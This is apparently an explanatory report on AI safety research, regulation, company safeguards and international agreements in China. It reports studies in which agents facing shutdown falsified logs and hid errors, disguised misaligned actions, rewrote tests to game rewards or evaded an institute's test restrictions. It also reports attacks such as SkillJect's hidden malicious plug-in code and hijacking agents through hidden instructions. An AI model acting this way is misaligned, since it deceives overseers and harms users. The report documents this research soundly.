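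By spring 2026 much of the work concerned agents. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile, tested ten leading models in situations where an agent could finish its task only by doing something malicious. Eight misbehaved more than 65% of the time, according to AI Safety in China. Agents facing possible shutdown falsified logs and hid errors to keep running. Agents that served a particular person or organisation bent the rules in its favour. Models that reasoned better did not misbehave less often, but they schemed less and broke rules more openly, with a justification. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers left the agents no honest way to finish the task.

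Realistic tests for agents take a long time to build by hand, but if a language model improvises the whole test, the details may contradict each other. *AutoControl Arena*, from Yang Min's team at Fudan, uses ordinary Python code for files, databases and tools, so a file that the agent deletes stays deleted. A language model writes the dialogue and other flexible parts. The team found that weaker agents caused harm through incompetence, while stronger ones disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour.

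That result is hard to reconcile with the first paper, which found that better reasoning made models more open about breaking rules. Both findings could be right, since the tests differ, but it is too early to assume that models will become either more candid or more secretive as they improve.

Shanghai AI Laboratory's AgentDoG is a model that monitors an AI agent, flags unsafe behaviour and explains where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. Its developers report that it diagnoses failures better than GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, although an independent comparison would be more convincing. They released it in three sizes of 4 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for a university to run, along with a benchmark of 500 agent interactions that people had checked.

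### CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes

Several of the institutions that do this research also belong to CnAISDA, which launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name uses the word for "network", which describes it more accurately than "association" in the English name.

The institute's members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, is its main public spokesperson. The most surprising member is the China Center for Information Industry Development, which coordinates industry bodies such as the semiconductor association and has little connection to AI safety. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) suggests that it may provide administrative support, or may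 represent industrial development to balance the safety researchers.

They trace CnAISDA to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI in the late 2010s. Britain and the United States launched their AI safety institutes around the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Chinese experts with good connections abroad then developed a body that could talk to these institutes and be acceptable to Beijing. Because it was a network, the government did not have to choose among rival institutions.

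The British and American governments created new agencies that test companies' models for dangerous biological and cyber abilities and do their own research. CnAISDA was not set up to do either. In autumn 2025 it had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no Chinese-language website, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*. Its exact relationship with the government was unclear, though an official from the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed that the government backed it. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations.

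CnAISDA's founding document calls for early warning thresholds for AI that could pose catastrophic or existential risks, but the network has no evident power to impose them on developers. Some members run their own tests, and Shanghai AI Laboratory has used the British institute's Inspect software. CnAISDA helps researchers mainly indirectly, by giving its members' experts more standing with officials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that the network hosted the first main session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in July 2025. That standing may help a scientist argue for a research programme, but CnAISDA had no money to fund one.

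### Exempt from filing, subject to ethics review

The rules exempt work not offered to the public, so a laboratory can remove a model's safeguards, train it to deceive people or attack it with thousands of hostile prompts without telling the CAC. But a university that put a deliberately misbehaving chatbot online for the public to study would become a provider, and the chatbot might have to pass tests it was built to fail.

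Zhang Linghan, who led one of the scholars' drafts of an AI law, told an interviewer that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red teaming and depends mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government" (ChinAI, *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*).

Ethics review is the main rule that applies before release. China issued general rules on ethics review in science and technology in 2023. The industry ministry and nine other bodies issued measures for AI on 2 April 2026. These require institutions to set up committees that review AI projects before they start. The draft required a committee only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped the phrase. Institutions can also have outside service centres do their reviews. Certain high-risk projects need a second review by experts, and the same centre may not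 do both reviews.

It is too early to know whether this will slow safety research. Safety researchers often make models misbehave on purpose, so a nervous committee could treat a study of deception as high-risk and delay it. A better-informed committee might approve the study quickly and spend its time on a company's most capable model. Much will depend on the supporting standards that CAICT and an electronics standards institute are planning, which will cover risk assessment, review procedures and reviewers' skills. CAICT may also open a service centre, and would then carry out reviews under standards it helped write.

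### What the filing system pays for

The filing creates steady demand for people who can write test questions, build classifiers and change how a model answers. Some Chinese testing already goes well beyond this. Concordia AI's *2024 in Review* counted over 40 Chinese safety evaluations, and at least three government-backed institutions had published tests for frontier risks.

But companies' own tests add little to public knowledge. The American research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found published safety results for only 31, or 3.6%, and nine had them at or before launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies must have tested more models than that, since public chatbots can't get a filing number without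 tests. But other researchers can't learn from results that only the regulator sees.

The filing also encourages developers to focus on the subjects that officials check. Drawing on conversations around the World AI Conference in July, Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026) write in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that leading Chinese developers generally treated safety as a compliance obligation, not a research priority of its own. People close to the regulators said that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information. Developers paid comparatively little attention to chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, and loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. These are impressions from one week in Shanghai, but they fit the national standard's emphasis on politics and discrimination.

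The same priorities appear in some research and public testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory's FLAMES benchmark tests models for Chinese values such as harmony, as well as more common kinds of harmlessness. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the authorities began building a benchmark in July 2026 that addresses problems such as data leaks and false answers.

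Companies' demand for safety researchers could change quickly if the rules on agents become stricter. In response to OpenClaw, Tsinghua University and Ant Group published a security framework, the Beijing AI Safety Institute released an audit tool, and CAICT and two universities disclosed and patched a vulnerability. TC260 has since published a report on agents that identifies 11 threats and proposes eight standards, including one on testing. Most of the threats are everyday ones such as data leaks, but the report also recommends limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene. Companies subject to such standards would need researchers with skills much closer to those used to study loss of control.

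### Do the skills carry over to alignment?

Content control and safety research share many methods. To stop a chatbot from supporting separatism, engineers collect bad answers, train a classifier to recognise them, teach the model to refuse and measure how often it fails. They could use the same steps to stop it from explaining how to make nerve gas. Unlearning could remove a model's knowledge of a banned book or of a dangerous virus.

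Researchers can also move from one field to the other. In 2023, Huang Minlie of Tsinghua and four colleagues published a safety test for Chinese models that combined eight kinds of unsafe scenario with six kinds of attack, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Safety Assessment of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026). A year later, Huang led one of the groups on Concordia's list of frontier safety researchers.

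The methods work less well when the text gives no sign that anything is wrong. A censor can usually tell from an answer whether it breaks the rules, but a log that an agent has falsified may look normal. *SkillJect*, another of the 2026 papers, tested a similar weakness. It hid malicious code in the helper scripts of plug-ins for coding agents and used innocent-looking instructions to get the agents to run it. The attack succeeded 95% of the time across four models, compared with 11% for cruder attempts. The safety filters caught obviously malicious instructions but missed those that looked like a normal step in the work.

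CAICT found a similar split when it tested agents in the second quarter of 2026. According to ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, the agents' content was generally under control, apart from some false answers, but they often behaved harmfully in other ways. This is good evidence that controlling an agent's content doesn't automatically make it safe.

Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on national security, finds that Chinese models are becoming more ideologically aligned and that agents based on DeepSeek follow malicious instructions far more often than American ones. Yet most of the safety gap between the two countries' models disappears without OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*. Years of work on political content have apparently neither made Chinese models unusually hard to misuse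 nor left them far behind most American models in safety.

In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that frontier models' safeguards against misuse were improving but their safety against loss of control had stagnated. Its ratings include foreign models, so Chinese regulation cannot be the whole explanation. But one would expect this pattern if filters and refusals help against people who ask for dangerous information and do much less about a model with aims of its own.

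Content control may even conflict with one goal of alignment, getting models to be honest about what they know and do. A Chinese chatbot that deflects a question about Tiananmen has learned to withhold information from its user. Nobody has shown that this makes it less honest about other things, such as whether it finished a task. Chinese laboratories would be well placed to test this, though they have political reasons not to.

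### Money, chips and politics

Nick Corvino wrote in ChinaTalk in October 2026 that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" and few full-time jobs open to them. Published figures aren't detailed enough to confirm this. Chinese charities received an estimated 151 billion yuan in donations in 2023, of which 14.6 billion went to scientific research, but EconoTimes points out that nobody has separated out the share for AI safety. State grants are also hard to trace. Researchers often acknowledge the National Key R&D Program by grant number, but no central public source lists the titles and amounts of its grants.

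Researchers in China have difficulty using foreign money. A foreign non-profit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner, and money for a temporary project must pass through the partner's bank account. A foundation in California therefore can't simply pay an independent researcher in Chengdu. Corvino argues that the rules on funding and non-profits favor work inside established institutions, which is consistent with the large share of research groups at universities.

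Computing power is scarce as well. Practitioners told Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's AI chips were roughly two generations behind the best foreign ones, and that developers still trained their leading models largely on foreign chips through partners abroad. Several argued that American export controls make AI less safe, because a company short of chips will cut back on testing. They would benefit from looser controls, though, and a company that sees safety as a compliance cost might use extra chips to train a larger model instead. The argument is stronger for university groups, which can study a model of AgentDoG's size with fairly little computing power but would struggle to run thousands of long tests on a frontier agent.

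American restrictions can also discourage joint research. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars organisations under American jurisdiction from trading with it or transferring technology to it. The listing doesn't forbid non-commercial contact, but according to AI Frontiers it is likely to discourage such contact, because the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI.

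China's political limits on publishing technical findings seem fairly loose. Concordia AI publishes risk ratings of 47 frontier models in Chinese and English, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical misuse, manipulation and loss of control. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Concordia staff also briefed OpenAI employees in San Francisco in October 2026. CAICT, by contrast, mostly leaves out the names of the models it tests.

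Writing about AI's effects on society is riskier. In the blog post that Irene Zhang translated, Liu Shengyu of DeepSeek wrote that AI might lead to communism, then stopped there for fear that censors would block the post. A Chinese group would find it harder still to study how a government could use AI to entrench its own power, at least if that government was China's. None of the 12 technical papers that AI Safety in China selected in spring 2026 appears to address that question.

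## What do Chinese developers do to keep powerful models safe?

For a long time, Chinese developers published little about safety beyond what the filing required. But since August 2026, several have delayed the release of a powerful model, reduced its hacking ability or paid outsiders to test it. The rules on generative AI did not require them to do any of this.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, had already made similar promises, signing voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance that works closely with CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models before release and be more open about them. A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty. The promise to be more open seems to have had little effect at first, because developers had published safety results for few Chinese models by September 2026, although that count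 includes models from before the pledge.

A frontier safety framework sets out in advance which dangerous abilities a developer will look for and what it will do if a model has them, which is more demanding than a promise to run tests. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies worldwide had one by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. In China, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI wrote a framework with "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" for early warnings. The laboratory has used it to assess seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, deception, self-copying and AI research that escapes human control. But the laboratory is a state-backed research institute, and its red lines don't bind the companies that sell chatbots.

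### From content filters to dangerous abilities

In April 2025 Alibaba and a state standards institute published an unusually detailed account of how a Chinese company makes its models safe. Alibaba first trains a model on examples that reflect Chinese rules and culture. Before release, its staff attack the model with two in-house tools. Moyu simulates real use, and RedChain automatically writes attacks that can run over several turns, mix languages, and combine text with images.

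More protection comes after launch. If Alibaba has already approved an answer to a common question, the chatbot gives that answer. Otherwise, software screens the question and the model's reply. Outsiders who test the finished chatbot are therefore testing this software as well as the model. People who download the model don't get the software and would have to add their own.

*AI Safety in China* pointed out that most of this work was meant to comply with Chinese rules, and that the account did not discuss catastrophic risks. But the tools could serve either purpose. For example, a company can use the same attack software to test whether a model will produce banned slogans or instructions for making nerve gas.

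Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, took a clearer step towards the second purpose in August 2026 with GLM-5.3. The model was good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) compared it with American models. Z.ai at first held back the model's weights (its trained parameters) and planned a staged release. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that the company also added safeguards against malicious requests and reserved the most sensitive features for security partners it had vetted. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, to Wagner's knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release.

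Z.ai also published a register of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel, and classed over 1,000 of them as critical or high. It presented the model as useful to defenders. A delay helps them if they repair flaws before attackers get the same tool. But vetting partners makes little difference once anyone can download the weights, and attackers are already experimenting with AI. In the week of the release, researchers at the security company Dream found that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

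Moonshot and Tencent instead limited what their models could do. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent restricted the cybersecurity data used to train Hy4, which it launched in November. Limiting an open-weight model's abilities is probably harder to undo than teaching it to refuse. Someone who removes the refusals can use whatever the model knows, but adding knowledge it never learned takes more data and computing power. However, a model limited in this way is also less useful to the defenders Z.ai had in mind.

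At the launch, Tencent (2026) promised to publish Hy4's weights together with a system card, a document that describes a model's abilities, tests and risks. The card runs to 81 pages and includes outside evaluators' tests for frontier risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek also commissioned a third party to examine whether its V4 Pro system could escape human control. An outside evaluator has less reason than the developer to overlook a bad result, but the developer still chooses the evaluator and decides what to publish. Alibaba put new guardrails on its latest flagship model and kept a more powerful version closed. Safety may not have been the main reason for keeping it closed, since Alibaba can also charge for a closed model.

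DeepSeek has also worked on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in training without doing what the developer wanted, according to the October 2026 issue of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. For example, an agent told to make a program pass its tests might rewrite the tests. Reward hacking is related to loss of control but milder, and developers have a commercial reason to prevent it, because customers won't pay for an agent that cheats. The same issue reported that ByteDance had set up a new safety department. The department's influence will depend on whether it can delay a launch.

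Foreign visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 thought that Chinese developers saw safety mainly as a compliance cost. Most of these steps came later, so the companies may have changed quickly, perhaps because AI agents broke into real systems that summer. Their leaders are also saying more in public. Tsinghua CISS notes that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Tang Jie of Z.ai have both publicly discussed AGI and safety evaluation. Still, the measures differ between companies, and each company could drop its own with the next model.

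### What independent tests measure

Four organisations outside the companies have published results on Chinese models, but they ask different questions.

| Evaluator | What it tests | How it reports results |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Dangerous abilities and safeguards in models from 15 developers worldwide | An index for each of four kinds of risk |
| CAICT | Safety of Chinese models, including whether coding models help attackers | Four risk levels, mostly without models' names |
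| US Department of Commerce | Individual Chinese models, compared with American ones | Occasional assessments |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Individual models' safeguards and behaviour | Findings on named models |

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. According to *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, it was the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. Concordia AI created it because developers' own reports follow no common standard, and one-off outside tests can't show changes over time.

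Concordia AI found in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving, then announced in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. These findings are compatible because the indices reflect both what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. As a much simplified example, suppose risk equals a model's ability score multiplied by the share of dangerous requests that get past its safeguards. An old model with an ability score of 40 that lets half of them through has a risk score of 20. If its successor has an ability score of 90 and lets only 30% through, its risk score is 27, which is higher despite the better safeguards.

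Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform in July. If the new version uses harder or different tests, they could account for part of the rise.

CAICT's best-documented tests, from July 2025, were of coding models. It rated two high-risk, nine medium-risk, three low-risk and one "controllable", its lowest risk category. AI Safety in China reported that most of the models lacked sufficient safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

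CAICT has also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. With Ant Group, it found that 6% of the reasoning by DeepSeek's R1 involved sensitive categories, according to ChinAI. "Sensitive" may include politics, so the figure does not measure danger. A test that checks only final answers could miss such content. CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model from 2025 produced harmful content three times as often when testers tried to lure it into doing so. Similarly, Chinese and Singaporean researchers found that such attacks were 37% more likely to succeed against five open-source reasoning models than against the models they were built from.

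For the 2026 round, companies register to have their models assessed, and CAICT issues certificates and publicises results. Companies that expect to do badly can stay away, so a list of certified models won't be a fair sample of the industry. The industry ministry's planned benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, as Chen reports, the same numbers as in the national standard for chatbots. Its six dimensions are content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. It will include attempts to get round a model's safeguards, but none of the six dimensions directly measures whether a model can help make a weapon or can resist its operators.

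In the best-known American result, from a 2025 government test, agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions. The evaluators hid these instructions in material that an agent read while doing a job for somebody else. The test therefore measured how easily a stranger can hijack an agent, not how readily a model helps a criminal who asks. The ratio is also hard to interpret without a baseline, since 12 times 0.5% is 6% and 12 times 8% is 96%.

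In July 2026, AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reported that Britain's institute had found DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards easy to get around, which leaves the model open to misuse. A month later, Kimi K3 evaded the institute's test restrictions, a small loss of control. A developer could fix either problem without fixing the other. According to Thorbecke, a Shanghai safety laboratory linked to Fudan University examined five open-weight models and could already measure precursors of a loss of control in them.

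These results can disagree without any of them being wrong. A model that refuses to write attack code would do well in CAICT's test, yet a hidden instruction might still hijack it. A weak model with no safeguards might do badly on a test of refusals but get a low risk score on Concordia AI's index, because it can't do much damage. Results also depend on whether the evaluators tested a company's app, with all its filters, or the bare model. The evaluators have their own interests too. CAICT works under the ministry that promotes China's technology industry, while the US Department of Commerce compares Chinese products with those of American rivals. More published detail on individual models would help, but by June 2026 the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, weeks or months after the models' release.

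### Open weights and the safeguards they lose

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter questions, close the accounts of people who misuse it and correct the model. It loses all of this control when it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The published model still has the refusals its developer trained into it, but they are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can change them. Research published in May 2026 showed that people could do this quickly, according to Lawfare. In the simplified calculation above, the newer model's risk would rise from 27 to 90 if a user removed its safeguards. For an open-weight model, the ability score may therefore be the better guide to the harm a determined person could do.

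China has strong reasons to accept this risk. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* explains that publishing models helps to build an industry around Chinese AI chips and brings Chinese technical standards to poorer countries. Publishing models also supports China's diplomacy. Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, just before the World AI Conference in July 2026. It ranked in the top three on one international index and was much cheaper to run than the leading American models. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that advantages like these underpin China's bid to help write the world's rules on AI. Trivium China calls the popularity of Chinese open models a once-in-a-generation opportunity, since there are few cheap and open American alternatives.

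Companies are less united than the state on open models. Technicians at Moonshot told a visitor in May that its researchers favoured open models, while its marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones, according to The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*. ByteDance publishes only some of its models. If more companies close their best models to make money, open weights will be less of a safety problem for China, whatever its officials decide.

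Graham Webster concludes in Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models* that Chinese officials didn't see the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 in 2026 as an unacceptable risk. That is a reasonable inference, because officials had ample opportunity to object. The Interim Measures gave them no clear way to stop a developer that published weights without running a service, but they could still have pressured the companies informally.

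Many observers expect tighter limits as the models improve. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted in *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), thinks China may decide, as the United States did, that the most capable models are too dangerous to release, especially in open form. The Jamestown Foundation sees signs of "tiered governance", with stricter rules for riskier models, which is close to what the legal scholars Liao and Zhang proposed. Trivium China noted that in July Xi both endorsed open source and called for new laws and risk monitoring, which could mean more controls on releasing new open models.

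Hardly anyone in the Chinese debate wants to end open release altogether. The debate is mostly about which models should be released openly, and deciding that requires someone to measure a model's dangerous abilities before it comes out. Moving a model into a stricter category after publication could still restrict Chinese companies that use it, but it wouldn't get back the copies people have already downloaded.

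### The draft export controls

On 7 July 2026 Reuters reported that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese AI models. FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) recounts that the United States had briefly imposed controls on Anthropic's latest products in June because of their hacking ability. China published its draft controls on 16 October, listing 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters.

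China already has a catalogue that sorts technology into three groups. Companies may not export prohibited technologies at all, need a licence for restricted ones, and can export everything else freely if they register the contract, as Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies* explains. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes what the AI draft would control and what it would leave alone:

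| A Chinese company wants to | Under the draft |
|---|---|
| Install a restricted model on servers in another country | Controlled |
| Let foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not covered |
| Share technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Export restricted technology as open source | Simplified licensing |

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse. The list is not yet final. Until it takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Concordia AI concluded that the controls did not mean the end of open-weight models.

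The draft covers copies of powerful models but not access rented through a programming interface, even though a criminal abroad can do much the same harm with either. That gap is odd for a safety measure, and the draft makes more sense as a way to keep valuable know-how in China. A contributor to DigiChina's July forum, *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, had already found it unclear whether the talk of export controls came from concern about AI's dangers or from fear that technology would leak.

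The simplified licence could matter more for safety than the rest of the draft. Khawam argues that export controls on open-weight models can work only at the right chokepoints, and the last one the developer controls is just before publication. If a company needs a licence for the first open release of a restricted model, officials can ask about hacking or biological weapons before copies spread. Whether they do will depend on what the application must contain, and a quick form would preserve openness but add very little safety.

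### Do Chinese models threaten American security?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published *Red Lines* in June 2026. Its author, Daniel Remler, argues that Chinese AI threatens the United States in two ways. The Chinese state can use the models for cyberattacks, weapons, surveillance and propaganda. The spread of the models can also do damage without any action by Beijing, because foreign companies and governments come to depend on software that contains security flaws and reflects the Chinese Communist Party's view of the world.

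Remler first points to the National Intelligence Law of 2017, which requires all organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, and concludes that any Chinese company can become an instrument of the state. Remler also takes no comfort from Chinese models being somewhat behind American ones, because a model that can run a cyberattack without help is dangerous even if a better one exists.

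That last point is convincing, but others are less so. *Red Lines* states that China's rules give the authorities access to model parameters, but Article 19 of the Interim Measures doesn't mention them. Remler also describes Chinese AI governance as a tool of political control, not of safety in the Western sense. This was a fair summary of the binding rules in June and largely still is. But political control alone would not explain why Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 or why Tencent cut back its cybersecurity data. The companies made both decisions themselves, after CNAS published.

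In November a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that open-weight Chinese models were already widely used in the American economy, that much of this use was hard to track, and that ordinary evaluations might miss important differences in how the models behave. The committee's chairmen compared the models to Huawei telephone equipment. Congress warned against that equipment in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and replacing it later cost billions of dollars.

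The comparison is only partly right. If an American company runs a downloaded model on its own computers without an internet connection, the developer in Beijing can't monitor it or switch it off. Any hidden flaw or trained bias would remain. Moving to another model would still be inconvenient, but probably much easier for most companies than replacing telephone masts.

The main replies concern a ban that the Trump administration has floated. KrASIA's *Why open-weight AI is the new frontier in the US-China tech race* reports that American technology companies large and small are protesting against restrictions on open-weight models from any country. The commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) adds that a ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage without making anyone safer, since people elsewhere could still get the models. It also notes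 that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to defend itself when an unreleased American agent broke in. This one case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers, but it is evidence against judging a model's danger by its country of origin.

These replies don't really answer CNAS, whose six recommendations do not include a ban. Most call for better information: security alerts, classified tests, regular meetings with allies, and a government assessment of each advanced Chinese model within 72 hours of its release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) makes a compatible argument, that governments should first learn in detail how people use Chinese open models.

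Faster assessments would help American users understand the models they had downloaded, but would come too late to stop others from getting a dangerous one. Before the weights are public, only the developer, the evaluators it gives access to and Chinese officials can find the danger and stop the release.

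## What have China and other governments agreed on AI safety?

China has joined several declarations on AI safety since 2023, and in September 2026 it agreed with the United States to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. None of these agreements is a treaty, and none is known to require a government or a company to test, limit or delay a powerful model. Article 6 of the Interim Measures encourages international exchange, but leaders, diplomats and trade officials made the agreements.

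Leaders often end a meeting without a joint text. Each government then publishes a readout, its own summary of the discussion, and decides what to include. A commitment is much more reliable if it appears in both readouts than if it appears in only one.

### China's initiative and the Bletchley Declaration

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. The initiative calls for AI to stay under human control, for testing based on risk, and for joint efforts to keep AI away from terrorists and organised criminals. It also calls on countries to respect each other's sovereignty when they supply AI abroad. It opposes "exclusive groups" and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains, which is clearly a complaint about American controls on chips.

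No other government signed the initiative, and it isn't binding, even on China. Chinese diplomats have since used it as a list of China's positions, including support for discussions at the United Nations about a new international AI body. A foreign government can support the passage on human control without accepting the one on supply chains, but China usually presents them together.

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries, including China, the United States and Britain, joined the European Union in agreeing to the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, represented China. The signatories recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either because people misused them or because the models did not follow human intent. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

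The governments that signed the declaration agreed to identify shared risks, build a scientific understanding of them, develop their own policies, cooperate where appropriate, and meet again. They set no deadlines and did not assign anyone to monitor compliance. But China had signed a declaration that describes both misuse and loss of control as international problems, ten months before TC260 published its first framework on them.

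The summit's most useful product was probably the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular scientific review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. China was one of the governments that nominated its advisory panel. China did not join the summit's more practical agreement, in which a smaller group of governments and several AI companies supported testing new models before and after release.

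China attended the ministers' session at the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign their statement, which committed governments to work on thresholds for severe risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, it signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that had little to do with catastrophic risks, while the United States and Britain refused to sign. China did not join the network of AI safety institutes that the United States convened in November 2024, although CnAISDA now gives foreign institutes a Chinese counterpart.

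### Geneva and the statement on nuclear weapons

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in California in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American delegation, and a foreign ministry official led the Chinese one, which included the CAC, the science ministry and the economic planning agency.

According to both readouts, the officials compared their approaches to AI risks and the talks were constructive. The American readout also mentions concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China), while the Chinese one records a protest against American restrictions on China's AI industry and says that the United Nations should be the main channel for global governance. The officials announced no joint measures and no date for another meeting.

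On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. Both governments reported the nuclear commitment in nearly identical words, which makes it the firmest statement on AI the two countries have made together.

The commitment is also narrow, because it covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system could misread satellite data and warn a president of incoming missiles, and the president, with ten minutes to decide, could believe the warning and order a launch. This wouldn't break the commitment, because a human made the decision. The leaders didn't restrict the use of AI in early warning, choosing targets or recommending a response, and they set up no way to verify what either side does.

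Two months earlier, at a September 2024 conference on military AI in Seoul, about 60 countries had endorsed a broader blueprint, under which humans would also control the steps that inform a decision to use nuclear weapons. China declined to endorse it, although it had signed a more general call for responsible military AI in The Hague in 2023. A promise that covers only the final decision constrains a nuclear power very little, because few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine anyway.

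### Two years without talks

The Geneva group never met again. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue*, the two governments held no further formal talks on AI risks for two years, until they agreed to resume them in May 2026.

Neither government publicly explained the pause. Donald Trump's return to the presidency in January 2025 may be part of the explanation, since the new administration put winning the AI race ahead of safety and soon began a trade war with China. It can't be all of it, because Biden's officials had eight months after Geneva to hold a second round. The Chinese protest about export controls suggests another reason. China wanted to discuss the restrictions, while the Americans wanted to keep them separate from talks about risk.

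Contact between the leaders resumed first. Xi and Trump met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025 and extended a truce in the trade war. The Chinese readout listed AI, telecoms fraud and infectious diseases among the subjects on which the countries could cooperate.

### The dialogue agreed in Beijing

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017 (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China*, 2026). On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI. Guo said the countries need to work together to promote AI development and improve its governance (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). His published statement gives no agenda, date or list of participants.

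Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, described a more specific purpose. He ranked talks on "AI protocols" among the visit's three most important achievements, and wanted them to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminal gangs. The two descriptions are compatible, but they would lead to different talks. Chinese officials could use theirs to bring up chips and market access. Talks based on Bessent's description would focus on misuse and might leave out loss of control. They could also become awkward for China, because its companies publish powerful open-weight models that non-state actors can download.

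Before the visit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, suggested a wider discussion of safety, saying that the countries should "check brakes before setting off". DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* described the promise of the new channels as uncertain.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but it took about four months. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington. Asia Times reported that the risks of frontier models and the protection of intellectual property would top the agenda for the leaders' meeting. Intellectual property is more an American commercial grievance than a safety problem.

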